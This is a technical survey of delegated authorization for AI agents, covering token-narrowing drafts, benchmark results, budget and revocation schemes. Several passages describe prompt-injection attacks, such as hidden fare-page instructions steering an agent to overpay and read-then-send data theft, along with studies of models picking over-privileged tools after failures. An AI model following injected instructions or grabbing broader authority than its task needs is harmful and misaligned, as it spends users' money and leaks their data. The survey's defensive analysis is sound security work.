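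Niyikiza replied that the design is for services in different organisations, which shouldn't have to share a secret key, and that parent tokens stay valid on purpose, because an agent such as A often engages several others while it keeps working. Niyikiza added that every token in the chain is bound to its holder's key, so C can't use A's token without A's private key. Niyikiza conceded that the design lacks the property Madden described and promised to add the comparison to the draft's security considerations.

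The reply resolves the main worry. If C sends AirOne the root token alone, AirOne will demand a statement signed with A's key, and C can't produce one. This protects against simple copying better than an ordinary macaroon, which works for anyone who has it. In Madden's example, however, the token goes back to an agent higher up the chain, and protection in that case depends more on the implementation. If C sends A's own token to A as evidence that C may do something, A has to demand the same signed proof from C. An agent that acts on a valid token just because it appears in a message could be fooled, and AirOne couldn't detect this because A has the key.

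Niyikiza's reply is weakest when two processes share a key. Suppose A starts a helper program that uses A's key, and gives the helper a token limited to $50. The chain also includes the root token, so the helper can present that token alone, sign with A's key, and get AirOne to allow payments of up to $800. A macaroon or a Biscuit token would have held the helper to $50, provided it couldn't read A's own copy. Biscuit's re-keying also suggests that Niyikiza could have kept this protection when moving to public-key signatures. The reply states the assumption that agents don't share private keys, and the draft recommends separate keys for agents that plan and agents that call tools, but the verification procedure doesn't require parent and child to have different keys.

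Asor's later draft acknowledges that parent tokens remain valid and lists three mitigations: short lifetimes combined with key binding, the parent hash, and early revocation. The parent hash seems out of place because it stops somebody from attaching a child token to the wrong parent, but not from replaying the parent without a child.

### What the checks cost and which attacks they stop

Prakash's preprint from March 2026 describes the Agent Identity Protocol and reports tests of working code. The protocol uses an ordinary signed token for a single delegation and a Biscuit token for a chain. It has six rules for delegation:

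- A child may not add tools, raise the budget or extend the expiry.
- The root sets the maximum number of re-delegations, which is three by default.
- Each re-delegation must include a text field stating its purpose, and the field may not be empty.
- An agent created for one short job gets its own new key and a token that typically lasts minutes.
- An agent whose identity is a web address can replace its key gradually, with the old and new keys overlapping. An agent whose identity is the key itself has to take a new identity.
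- Tokens should last less than an hour, which the protocol relies on in place of a revocation system. Agents authenticate each other through ordinary web certificates where they have web addresses.

A verifier can check the first three from the token. The others are mostly about how operators manage keys and lifetimes.

Prakash measured the overhead in two programming languages, Rust and Python, on a single Apple computer.

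| Test | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verify one ordinary signed token | 1,000 | 0.049 ms in Rust, 0.189 ms in Python |
| Verify a chain with five re-delegations | 100 | 0.745 ms in Rust, 0.447 ms in Python |
| Call a tool over HTTP | 100 per condition | 0.301 ms without authentication, 0.481 ms with a chain |
| Complete a task with two agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 2.35 ms of overhead in 2,749 ms, or 0.086% |

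The chain with five re-delegations was about 2.2 KB in Python and 2.4 KB in Rust, which fits within the usual size limits on web request headers. Niyikiza's tokens are larger, at 1 to 4 KB each, and the draft advises sending chains in the request body instead.

Checking a few signatures plausibly takes far less time than running a language model. The tests are less informative about deployment between companies, because all the traffic stayed on one machine. A verifier may have to fetch the root's public key from another organisation's website, and a local test doesn't capture that delay. Prakash also compared the protocol with a baseline that had no authentication, and lists a comparison with real OAuth as future work. The tests therefore don't show how much time is saved by not calling the issuer at each step, which is the figure most relevant to choosing between the two designs.

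Prakash ran six attacks 100 times each against each of three setups: the new protocol, unsigned requests and ordinary signed tokens. The attacks were calling a tool outside the scope, re-delegating past the limit, using an expired token, signing with the wrong key, leaving the purpose empty and altering a token. The new protocol blocked all 600 attempts, and the unsigned setup blocked none. The ordinary tokens blocked 400 but let through every re-delegation past the limit and every empty purpose.

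The 600 attempts repeat six attacks 100 times each, and a verifier that refuses an expired token once should refuse it every time, so this is closer to six tests than to 600. The two attacks that only the new protocol stopped were exceeding the depth limit and leaving the purpose field empty, and ordinary tokens have neither the limit nor the field. The purpose rule is also easy to satisfy, since an agent could write anything in the field. The six attacks didn't include a stolen key or a request replayed before its token expired, and Prakash acknowledges that the token alone doesn't prevent such a replay. In a separate test that is more relevant to narrowing, Prakash made 100 attempts to create a child token with extra tools, a larger budget or a later expiry, and both implementations refused them all.

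A chain of narrowed tokens can't limit an agent at a service that doesn't require a token, and this is probably a bigger obstacle to adoption than the overhead of verification. Prakash cites a 2025 scan by the security company Knostic of about 2,000 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools. None of them had authentication.

### How the drafts differ

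Niyikiza, Asor, and Liu and colleagues all want a service to be able to check how authority narrowed at each step, but they disagree about who should sign each step.

| | Token exchange (RFC 8693) | Niyikiza | Asor | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs a new delegation | The issuer | The parent token's holder | Not fully specified | The issuer, and optionally the delegating agent |
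| Contact with the issuer at each step | Required | Not needed | Not needed | Required |
| What the service can check about narrowing | Nothing; it sees only the final scope | Every step, offline | Every step, offline, with a stored revocation list if the tokens refer to one | Each recorded step, though it may have to look up the agents' keys |
| What the service learns | The user, the final scope, the current agent and perhaps earlier ones | All the limits in the chain and the agents' keys | All the limits in the chain, the agents' key fingerprints and a named subject for each token | The agents, time and policy at each step, and perhaps a summary of the task |

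Asor's verification steps require AirOne to verify the root token with a trusted key and to verify the signature on every other token, but they don't specify whose key should have signed those other tokens. If AirOne's programmers accept any valid signature, C can use its copy of A's token to write a new child of that token with the full $800 limit, name its own key as the holder and sign the result itself. C can also insert the correct parent hash, because anyone with a copy of A's token can compute it. Asor presumably intends the parent's holder to sign, as in Niyikiza's draft, but two programmers could read the current text differently.

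The drafts also use the same field names but set different depth limits. With a maximum of 2, Niyikiza's draft allows a chain of three tokens, enough for A, B and C. Asor's draft requires the last token's position to be less than the maximum, so it allows only two tokens and AirOne would refuse C. Its depth check also uses only the root token's maximum, so if A lowers the maximum in B's token, the listed steps don't require AirOne to enforce the lower number.

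Liu and colleagues keep token exchange and add a signed record for each delegation. They want to let the delegating agent sign the record alongside the issuer, so that neither can invent a delegation alone or deny one afterwards. This would help an investigator who suspects the issuer. But the agent's signature is optional, and without it the service relies on the issuer alone, as it does today. Their design can also pause a delegation until the user approves it, for example when A wants to engage an agent for the first time. A chain that agents extend offline has no obvious point to pause for approval, unless somebody adds a separate step for it.

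Offline checking also exposes private information. AirOne has to see A's and B's limits to confirm that C's are narrower, so it learns that the user was prepared to spend $800 and was also considering RailCo, which is useful to a company that sets its own fares. Niyikiza warns that chains can reveal the structure of a task and recommends hiding them from parties that don't need to verify them, but AirOne does need to verify the chain. With token exchange, AirOne could receive a token for $420 and learn nothing about the larger budget. That seems a good reason to keep the issuer involved, or to have a trusted intermediary check the chain, when the seller could exploit the buyer's limits.

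### Where the proposals stand

Of the specifications in the table, only RFC 8693 is a published standard. The others are Internet-Drafts, which expire after six months unless someone renews them. As of October 2026, no working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the internet's standards body, had adopted any of them.

- Niyikiza's draft was still at version 01, dated 15 June, and expires on 17 December 2026. It didn't yet contain the comparison promised to Madden.
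- The draft by Liu and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, Cisco and Okta, was at version 00, dated 6 June, and expires on 8 December 2026.
- Asor submitted a first version on 27 August and a second in September, which expires on 7 March 2027.
- Hassan, whose verifier also checks every link in the chain, submitted version 01 on 2 September. It expires on 6 March 2027.

According to the Internet-Draft *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), the IETF's OAuth working group received a new charter in June 2026 that explicitly covers agents acting for users, and several dozen individual drafts now address some part of agent identity or delegation. Asor states an intention to converge with Niyikiza's design. Until the designs converge, a company that implements one of these drafts should expect the format to change and shouldn't assume that it can read tokens from another company's agents.

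## What narrowing leaves unprotected

The case for narrowing tokens rests on a short argument:

1. The user accepts anything that the root token permits.
2. Each child token permits a subset of what its parent permits.
3. An enforcement point checks every action against the chain.
4. So no agent in the chain can do harm that the user hasn't accepted.

If the first three statements are true, every individual payment or search by B or C is one that the root token permits, even if an attacker completely controls B's model. This is a large part of the argument's appeal. However, the conclusion is about harm, which also depends on how often agents act and which actions they combine. The chain checks can establish that each scope is a subset of the one above it, but the rest of the argument is weaker.

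### Actions that bypass the chain

A delegation chain limits an agent only when the agent has to use it. *EAIR* (2026), a preprint on companies that run several agents together, describes a test in which an employee's assistant can only look people up in a public directory, while a specialist agent can read their full records. The employee makes an ordinary request, without asking for private data, and the assistant passes it to the specialist. The specialist reads the record with its own permission and answers in free text. If the answer includes private fields, the employee learns something they had no right to see, even though nobody expanded any token's permissions.

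This is an example of the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own authority for somebody who lacks it. Niyikiza wants agents to act under the token they receive for the task instead of any standing authority. The specialist would then present a chain that covers only public fields, and the database would not release the rest. This works only if the specialist has no broader credential. If C has its own corporate account with AirOne, it can book through that account without AirOne ever seeing the user's limits.

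Agent software can also leave out the check. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, argues that common agent frameworks by default treat making a tool available as authorising its use. Giving C access to the payment tool doesn't establish that this user authorised this payment.

### Limits on each payment don't limit the total

Suppose the user intends $800 as the budget for the whole trip. A delegates to a flight agent and a hotel agent and lets each spend up to $500. Both limits are below $800, so both tokens are valid, but the two agents can spend $1,000 between them. In general, n children with a limit of L each can spend n × L, and the subset rule doesn't restrict n.

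A single agent can also exceed the budget. The amount limit in Niyikiza's draft applies to each call, and a set of permitted calls doesn't specify how often an agent may make them. AirOne refuses a replayed statement, but until C's token expires, C can sign a new statement and pay another $420.

One remedy is for A to split the budget, giving the flight agent $500 and the hotel agent $300, with each limit covering everything the agent spends. AirOne would then need to keep a running total for the flight agent's token, and share that total with RailCo if the token works at both. AirOne also can't tell whether A split the money honestly, because it sees the flight agent's chain but not the hotel agent's. So someone has to either trust A's bookkeeping or keep a central record.

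Splitting also makes the budget less flexible. If the flight costs $350 and the hotel costs $320, the trip comes to $670, but the hotel payment fails because it exceeds $300. The flight agent has $150 left over. Before A can give that money to the hotel agent, A has to make sure the flight agent can no longer spend it.

With a shared counter, both agents draw on the same $800, and every enforcement point checks the counter before allowing a payment. The counter has to check the balance and reserve the money in one indivisible step. Otherwise AirOne and HotelPlus could both read a balance of $800 and both approve $500. The services also can no longer decide offline, so if they can't reach the counter, they must refuse legitimate payments or risk overspending.

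*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) addresses a harder version of this problem, in which an agent can rewrite its own code, run several copies of itself and restore an earlier version. In the paper's example, an agent authorized to spend 100 units produces two successors. Each successor stays within the original grant, so a system that checks them separately lets the pair spend 200.

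Zhu and Wang propose that copying an agent must divide its remaining authority instead of duplicating it. If the original agent has spent 40 of its 100 units, its successors share the other 60. A central ledger deactivates the original and activates all the successors in one step, so the original and its successors can never spend at the same time. An agent restored from an old version gets a new identity, and the ledger doesn't give back the units already spent. The drawback is that every protected action depends on the ledger. If a network failure makes the ledger's current state unavailable, the system refuses or holds the action.

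Zhu and Wang prove that authority stays within the original grant if the ledger records every copy and every protected action passes through a checkpoint. They tested 32 prescribed decisions in two versions of the software, and all 64 results matched the rules. This is decent evidence that the prototype follows its specification, but not that it would work in deployment, where the hard part is probably finding every copy and closing every route around the checkpoint. The prototype also doesn't authenticate the agents that call it.

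### Harmful combinations

An agent that is allowed to read private files and send email can email a private file to a stranger. Each action may be acceptable by itself, but a token that permits both doesn't prohibit combining them.

An attacker who manipulates A could also have it copy a medical appointment from the calendar into the text of a flight search, which would reveal the appointment to whoever runs the search service. Giving calendar access and flight search to different agents helps only if the agents can't pass the information between them. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes looking for such combinations of permissions across a company's agents before the company deploys them.

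*Bounded Agents*, by an independent researcher, describes a gateway that checks for them while the agents are running. The gateway sits between the agents and their tools, and classifies each tool by the type of action it performs, such as reading or sending something outside the company. It also records the action types used in the session, including by other agents in the chain. An administrator lists the pairs of action types that are prohibited. If reading and external sending are a prohibited pair, the gateway blocks anything from being sent outside once an agent has read something. The administrator can also prohibit longer sequences, for example to catch an agent that reads a document, writes the contents to a new file and then sends that file to a colleague.

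The gateway allows an action only if it passes all six checks:

- The agent has a verified identity in the chain.
- The action is within scope, completes no prohibited combination and stays within the session's budgets.
- The request belongs to this task and uses the current policy.
- A high-impact action has a single-use approval for those exact details.
- The audit log is available to record the action.
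- The action fits the purpose that the user declared at the start.

The preprint proves that no sequence of allowed actions can produce a prohibited outcome, under three assumptions. The list must contain at least one pair of necessary actions for every such outcome, the gateway must decide requests one at a time, and the list must not change during the session. Writing a list that complete is the hard part. The proof holds because an attacker needs both actions in the pair, and by the time an agent requests the second, the first is already in the history, so the gateway refuses.

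The gateway can lift the prohibition on a pair of actions for a session if the declared task authorises both. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a confidential report and email the summary to a client. The agent needs to read the report and send data externally, the same two actions an attacker needs to steal it. Prohibitions on longer sequences have no such exception.

The preprint reports tests on InjecAgent and AgentDojo, two public collections of attacks on agents. The AgentDojo test covered 609 combinations of task and attack. In each, the researcher simulated a fully compromised model by inserting the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one.

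| Attack | Success without the gateway | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, 544 attempts to steal data | 100% | 0% |
| The same attempts with one pair missing from the list | 100% | 39.9% |
| InjecAgent, 510 attempts to do direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| AgentDojo, stealing data | 75% to 100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| AgentDojo, destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo, manipulating data | 90.5% | 12.1% |

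The zeros are encouraging, but they depend heavily on the list, which the researcher wrote for these settings. When one pair was missing from the list, two-fifths of the thefts succeeded. The results depend just as much on how tools are classified. In a third collection, the gateway stopped 340 of 400 attacks, and the other 60 succeeded because two kinds of data-export tool were labeled as ordinary writing. An attacker can also read data in one session and send it in another, since the history covers only one session.

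The gateway's checks took at most a quarter of a millisecond in 99% of cases on an idle laptop. The larger drawback was that the agent completed fewer of the users' legitimate tasks. Across 949 AgentDojo runs, completion fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused everything that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve it. In the banking tasks, it fell from 68.8% to 50.0% under the stricter setting. Some companies would accept that loss to protect confidential records, but it seems large for an assistant that books trips.

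### Misuse within scope

The 60.4% in the table comes from attacks that need only one permitted action. Many of these attacks use prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in text an agent will read, such as a web page or email, and the model follows them. Suppose B reads a fare page with a hidden instruction to buy the most expensive ticket under $500. B then pays AirOne $499 with a valid token and signature. AirOne can't distinguish this payment from one the user wanted, because proof of possession shows only which key signed the request.

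The system in *Bounded Agents* checks each action against the declared purpose, but this helps only when the attack looks different from the task. Of the 18 AgentDojo attacks that still succeeded, 14 used the same type of action as the legitimate work, such as creating a calendar event. Better models reduce the problem but don't remove it. The preprint cites a competition with 272,000 injection attempts in which all 13 leading models complied at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%.

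Narrowing limits the damage, and a more exact scope limits it further. An attacker who controls C can't change the payee or the $420. *PAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues) takes this approach further by letting the user's task authorise only a specific operation, such as transferring $100 to Bob, instead of the transfer function in general. But even with the payee and amount fixed, C can buy a $420 ticket for the wrong day if its token doesn't specify a travel date.

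Sometimes a service offers no permission narrow enough for the task. *CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent for the average salary of one project's developers. The personnel system has no function for averages, so the agent needs permission to read individual records, which would also let it read the chief executive's salary. Veski and colleagues store the user's question in the token, and a language model at the issuer compares it with the final request. They call this a heuristic defence, and none of their three experiments measures how often it works.

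Even an exact scope can authorize the wrong payment. Nobody knows that C should pay $420 until B has read the fares, and reading them exposes B to injected instructions. If an attacker misleads B, B may choose the wrong amount and give C a valid token for it.

### Who chooses the narrower scope

The argument for narrowing also assumes that the user accepts everything in the root token, but users often don't know what they have accepted. In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) found that six of the connectors linking ChatGPT and Claude to services such as Gmail requested more permission than their advertised functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector offered only to read email, but its permissions covered 50 of Gmail's methods when 32 would have been enough, and the extra ones allowed it to change and delete email.

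Asking the user for permission more often doesn't necessarily help. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), one company reports that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. This suggests that users who approve nearly everything are a weak check on the occasional bad request, though it doesn't prove that they weren't reading the requests, since many were presumably reasonable.

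Models aren't reliably cautious either. The same preprint cites a test of 11 models in 544 scenarios, in which six models chose a tool with more privilege than necessary in over 30% of cases. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) found that labelling tools with their privilege reduced premature use of powerful ones, but models often chose them later anyway, especially after another tool had failed. Combining the labels with an instruction to use the least privilege worked better.

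Several researchers have therefore tried having software choose an agent's permissions before it starts. The software can leave out a permission the task needs, which makes the task fail, or include one the task doesn't need, which gives an attacker more to misuse.

In *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching*, El Helou, Troiani and colleagues (2025) use a trusted intermediary to send the user's original request to the issuer, which compares it with the permissions the agent asks for. They tested two methods. In the first, a language model describes the ideal tool for the task, and the software approves the agent's choice if it is the available tool closest to that description and similar enough. In the second, a language model decides whether the requested tool suits the task. The first method works poorly on tasks that need several tools together,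 because it judges each tool in isolation. They found that matching in general became less reliable as tasks needed more permissions.

Veski and colleagues tested a different method on the dataset El Helou and colleagues built, which has 1,217 possible permissions. They trained a small model to place requests and permission descriptions in the same mathematical space, so that a request lies close to the permissions it needs. The issuer puts the closest permissions in the root token, up to a fixed maximum, and stops early if similarity drops sharply. No task in the data needed more than three permissions.

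| Maximum permissions granted | Requests that received everything they needed | Granted permissions that were unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.7% | 40.2% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 75.6% |
| 20 | 93.9% | 86.9% |
| 60 | 96.9% | 95.4% |

With a maximum of ten permissions per request, about one request in eleven lacked a permission it needed, and three-quarters of the permissions granted were unnecessary. Veski and colleagues emphasise that their method removes 99.5% of unnecessary permissions, but that figure is relative to giving the agent all 1,217, and the method still leaves about six unneeded permissions per request. Those six may matter more than one would expect from so few, because the software chooses permissions that resemble the request. For example, a request to read a project's details could plausibly also give the agent permission to edit or delete the project.

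As a baseline, Veski and colleagues had a general language model, GPT-oss-120B, choose the permissions. It found everything needed for only 37.4% of requests and nothing useful for 53.0%. This baseline is fairly weak, since GPT-oss-120B is an open model and had to pick from a very long list in two steps. Veski and colleagues' own model did worse with services it hadn't seen in training. For those services, it found everything needed for 83.5% of requests when it could choose up to ten permissions, and 95.6% when it could choose up to 20.

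Zhu, Tseng and colleagues do this step without a model. The agent first submits a plan listing the methods it will call. Their software, MiniScope, then identifies the OAuth scopes that cover those methods, ranks a scope as broader if it allows more methods, and solves an optimisation problem to find the narrowest set that covers the plan. The user approves any new permission, and MiniScope blocks calls outside what the user has granted.

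The MiniScope paper compares the permissions MiniScope chose with those chosen by five language models, which received the same plans and the list of methods in each scope. The plans came from synthetic requests for ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack. The commercial models matched MiniScope's answer 70% to 83% of the time, and the open ones 20% to 34%. Most of the commercial models' errors were excessive permissions. In tasks across several applications, GPT 5's choices allowed 1.12 times as many methods as MiniScope's on average, and Qwen3-30B's allowed 2.19 times as many. Outlook led to more errors of insufficient permissions, because "Mail.ReadWrite" doesn't include everything in "Mail.Read", although its name suggests that it does.

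MiniScope seems the better choice when a trustworthy plan exists, but the plan comes from an agent that Zhu, Tseng and colleagues treat as untrusted. If an injected instruction adds "delete all emails" to the plan, MiniScope will calculate the smallest permission that allows the deletion, and only the user's refusal can stop it. In simulations of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. MiniScope also handles only a single agent, so it doesn't determine what authority one agent should delegate to another.

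"Smallest" can be ambiguous too, as *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) discusses. Suppose an agent could do its job with permission to read every calendar in the company, or with permission to read and edit just one. Neither scope contains the other. MiniScope chooses in such cases with a cost formula, which depends on somebody's judgement about which permission is worse.

When one agent delegates to another, the delegating agent is the obvious candidate to set the scope, because it knows the subtask. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) lets a coding agent propose each sub-agent's permissions, but only within a ceiling fixed before the agent reads any files, since those might contain injected instructions. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) trains a model to set the scope. In its case study, the main agent had to review a disputed land boundary and gave separate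 tools and files to an image analyst, a survey analyst and a legal analyst. The trained model granted much less access than the untrained one, and the task still succeeded. This is promising, but a single case can't establish an error rate.

Zhou and Zhang point out that scope selection may depend on a model, while the cryptography only prevents later agents from expanding the selected scope. If the root token's scope is badly chosen, even a perfect chain enforces the wrong limits.

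### When a scope is too tight

Missing permissions can undo the benefits of narrowing. If each request has a 90.9% chance of receiving everything it needs, a job with five independent requests has only a 62% chance of finishing without a permission error. A developer whose agent fails that often can easily fix this by giving it one broad token that always works and reusing it for every task.

The evidence that developers do this is indirect. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that the flexibility that makes agents valuable also tempts developers to give them broad tools and credentials from the start. In the studies of tool choice, agents turned to more powerful tools more often after a failure. If a broader credential is available, a scope that is slightly too tight could therefore lead an agent to use more authority than it would have used under a slightly looser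 one.

For this reason, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that researchers should measure how often a system refuses legitimate actions and how much work it creates for users, as well as how many attacks it stops. An easy way for agents to request one missing permission would also help. B could then ask A for access to a second airline instead of receiving A's whole token in advance.

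### How deep a chain may go

Engineers have disagreed for decades about whether to limit how far authority can be re-delegated. The designers of SPKI, a certificate system from the 1990s, chose a yes-or-no flag to control re-delegation after also considering a counter and no control at all.

The argument for having no control over delegation was that people can easily evade a ban. Someone who can't delegate can lend out their private key or make requests on another person's behalf, and lending keys is worse for security than delegating openly. The flag was meant for cases where an authority needs to deal directly with whoever uses its permission. For example, a government department might not want the manufacturers it licenses to license others.

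A counter limiting how many times a permission could be re-delegated appealed to people who wanted to stop permissions from spreading. SPKI's designers rejected it because nobody could predict the right number. A user may always need one more step, such as delegating to a temporary key for a laptop. The designers also observed that limiting the depth of a chain doesn't limit how many agents each agent can engage. Under the trip's maximum of two re-delegations, A could engage ten agents and each of those could engage ten more, putting 110 agents below A.

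The agent proposals of 2026 mostly use a counter anyway. Niyikiza, Asor and Prakash all include one, and Ibrahim and Li allow delegation chains up to a fixed length. *Bounded Agents* gives the main security reason, that every re-delegation adds another place where an attacker could compromise the authority. Agents also create other agents automatically, so a faulty one could keep delegating without anybody deciding that it should. A counter stops that loop and limits how many signatures AirOne must verify for one payment. A low enough maximum also has the same effect as the flag.

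The old objections still apply, and the right depth is probably even harder to predict for agents that plan as they go. Niyikiza's own warning that low limits encourage agents to reuse broader tokens resembles SPKI's argument about lending keys. A depth counter seems worth having to protect against runaway delegation, as long as the issuer sets it somewhat higher than the job is likely to need. It is a poor substitute for a budget, since 110 agents with $500 each could spend $55,000 without exceeding a depth of two.

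## What exactly a revocation withdraws

Scope and depth limits take effect when an agent creates a token, but users also need to take authority back afterwards. An order such as "revoke B" is ambiguous. B may hold one token for this trip and another for a different customer, and it has already engaged C. The order could revoke only B's token for the trip, everything B holds, or C's authority as well.

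### Five possible targets

| Target | Typical reason to revoke it | Who should be able to order it |
|---|---|---|
| One token | The task has finished, or the token has a mistaken limit | The holder, the agent that created it, and anyone above them |
| One holder's key, and so every token that names it | Somebody has stolen the key | The holder, or whoever operates the agent |
| One delegation, such as A's to B | A no longer needs B | A, and anyone above A |
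| Everything below a point in the chain | An attacker controls B and may have created more agents | Whoever engaged B, and anyone above them |
| Everything under a root token | The user has cancelled the trip | The user, or the issuer on the user's behalf |

A delegation can outlast a token. If A renews B's token every ten minutes, revoking the current token stops B only until the next renewal. Revoking the delegation stops the renewals too.

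The last column is partly a matter of judgement. *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) lets people revoke only the grants they made themselves. That seems too strict for a chain of agents. Suppose the user wants to stop C while A and B keep working. C's authority came from B, so under that rule the user would have to rely on B to withdraw it, and B may be the agent that went wrong. It makes more sense to let anybody above an agent in the chain revoke its authority. Unrelated agents shouldn't have this power, because they could easily sabotage somebody's work with a false revocation.

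Stolen keys need a different rule, because the operator has to act quickly and may not know every principal the agent serves. Anyone who can sign with a key should probably be able to revoke it. A thief could also revoke the key, but that would only end the thief's own ability to use it.

Supporting revocation can also reduce performance, and some delegations may not need it. *Revocation*, part of a USENIX paper on secure delegation, describes a system in which delegations can be made non-revocable where performance matters more. That might be reasonable for C's five-minute token to make one exact payment, but it would be a poor choice for A's four-hour token.

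Sometimes the right target is much broader than any in the table. In August 2025, a thief used stolen OAuth tokens from Drift, a sales chatbot owned by Salesloft, to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's Threat Intelligence Group dated the thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active token that connected Drift to Salesforce. This also disconnected customers whose tokens the thief had never used, which seems reasonable when there isn't time to work out which tokens are safe.

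Even this target was too narrow. On 28 August, Google reported that the thief had also compromised tokens for Drift's email integration and used them to read mail in a small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens as well.

### Recursive revocation in databases

The question of what a revocation does to grants further down the chain is about fifty years old. Griffiths and Wade worked on System R, an IBM database in which the creator of a table could grant other people rights over it and let them pass those rights on. They defined revocation as leaving the records as if the revoked grant had never happened.

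Their main example involves three people who each give rights to a fourth, who then passes them on. With names added, the grants are:

| Time | Grant | Rights |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Ann to Xia | Read, insert |
| 20 | Ben to Xia | Read, delete |
| 25 | Xia to Yan | Read, insert, delete |
| 30 | Cleo to Xia | Read, delete |

At time 35, Ben revokes everything he gave Xia. Xia keeps all three rights, because Ann gave her read and insert, and Cleo gave her read and delete. Yan keeps read and insert but loses delete, because Xia passed it to him at time 25 and, without Ben's grant, she would not have had it until Cleo's grant at time 30.

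The system finds this answer by comparing timestamps. When somebody loses a right, it looks up the earliest remaining grant of that right to them and revokes any grant they made before that time. It then repeats the process for each person affected. This avoids tracing every right back to the table's creator.

The timestamps also stop people from keeping a revoked right by granting it to one another in a circle. Suppose the creator gives Xia a right at time 10, Xia gives it to Yan at 20, and Yan gives it back to Xia at 30. If the creator now revokes Xia's right, Xia still appears to have it from Yan. But her grant to Yan is older than his grant to her, which is now her only source, so the system revokes her grant. Yan then has no source, so the system revokes his grant to Xia too.

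Ronald Fagin found a flaw in this mechanism in 1978. When one person grants another the same right twice, the system keeps only the earlier timestamp, and this can take away a right that somebody should keep. For example:

1. Ann gives Ben a right at time 10.
2. Ben gives it to Xia at time 20.
3. Cleo also gives it to Ben at time 30.
4. Ben gives it to Xia again at time 40, and the system ignores the duplicate.

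If Ann now revokes her grant, Ben's earliest remaining source dates from time 30. The system therefore revokes the grant he made to Xia at time 20, and Xia loses the right. But if Ann had never granted anything, Ben's grant at time 40 would have been valid. Fagin's correction keeps every grant, including duplicates, and he proved that the modified mechanism works correctly.

Griffiths and Wade themselves noticed a different problem. Ann may have given Xia a right specifically so that Xia could pass it to Yan, in which case she will expect Yan to lose it when she revokes it. But Yan keeps the right if somebody else had also given it to Xia before Xia passed it on. Ann can't predict this because she can't see the other grants Xia has received. They solved this with an optional label. If Ann labels her grant and Xia uses the same label when passing the right to Yan, Ann's revocation removes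 Yan's right regardless of Xia's other grants.

### Three choices

Not every revocation should spread. Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues (2001), in *Revocations*, classified revocation schemes by three choices with two options each, which makes eight schemes. Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues, in *Resilient Delegation Revocation with Precedence for Predecessors is NP-Complete*, describe the choices as follows:

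- **Propagation.** A local revocation affects only the person who loses the right. A global one also affects the people they passed it to.
- **Dominance.** A weak revocation leaves grants from other people alone. A strong one also overrides grants from people whose own authority depends on the revoker.
- **Resilience.** If the revoker simply deletes a grant, somebody else can make it again. A negative authorization is an explicit ban, which blocks new grants until the revoker lifts it.

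Whether revoking someone's access should also revoke the grants they made depends on the reason for the revocation. Cramer and colleagues contrast an employee who moves to another job, whose grants should usually stand, with one who has abused their access, whose grants should probably be revoked. Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia (1997), in *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases*, objected that under Griffiths and Wade's design, a cascading revocation after a promotion would delete every grant the promoted employee had made, and somebody would have to make them all again. They proposed offering a non-cascading revocation as well.

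For agents, the token format largely determines whether revoking one agent's token also stops the agents it delegated to. In Niyikiza's design, C's chain includes B's token, so if AirOne refuses any chain that contains a revoked token, revoking B's token also stops C, and nobody has to find C first. But a local revocation, which would stop B and leave C working, is impossible, so A would have to issue C a new token to keep it working. With token exchange, each deployment decides whether revoking B's token also stops C.

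Some agent platforms keep such a record for agents rather than tokens. *xChk* (MacGuire, 2026) describes an identity service that stores each agent's parent. When somebody deletes an agent, the service revokes all its descendants and their API keys (the secret strings they use to log in). This is the developer's own account, and the code isn't public.

Dominance matters when C has two sources of authority. Suppose A and B have both delegated authority to C, and A finds that C is leaking data. A weak revocation by A leaves B's delegation to C in place. A strong revocation removes that delegation too, which is possible because B's own authority comes from A. A would surely want a strong revocation in this case, but not if it just no longer needed C.

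Resilience is probably the most important of the three when a model makes the delegations. If a hidden instruction led A to delegate to a malicious agent, and the user deletes that delegation, the same instruction may lead A to make it again. A ban would prevent this only if it identifies the malicious agent by something the agent can't easily replace, so a ban on one key is weak if the agent can generate another in a millisecond.

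In Bertino and colleagues' design, a ban makes existing grants unusable without deleting them, so lifting the ban restores them all. An administrator can therefore also use a ban to suspend someone's access during an investigation without destroying the grants that depend on that access.

Cramer and colleagues found that bans can interact so that somebody gets access even though every chain of grants leading to them includes a person who has banned them. This can happen under Hagström and colleagues' definition, in which one person's ban overrides another person's grant unless the grantor has an independent source of authority. The definition counts a source as independent even when another ban has already disabled it.

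Cramer and colleagues prove that under a safer definition, deciding who has access is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every large case. The problem becomes manageable if chains have a maximum length or if the principals form a tree. This gives depth limits for agents another small advantage.

### When two agents authorise the same one

Suppose the user asks agent A to book flights and agent B to book hotels. Both delegate payment to agent C, and C delegates filing the receipts to agent D. What should happen to C and D if A withdraws its delegation to C?

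Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, a preprint by three independent researchers, answer this for one common policy, in which an agent has authority as long as at least one valid path connects it to the root. They treat agents as points in a graph, G, and delegations as arrows, or edges, between them. If reach(G) is the set of agents that a path from the root can reach, then revoking edge e should disable:

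reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

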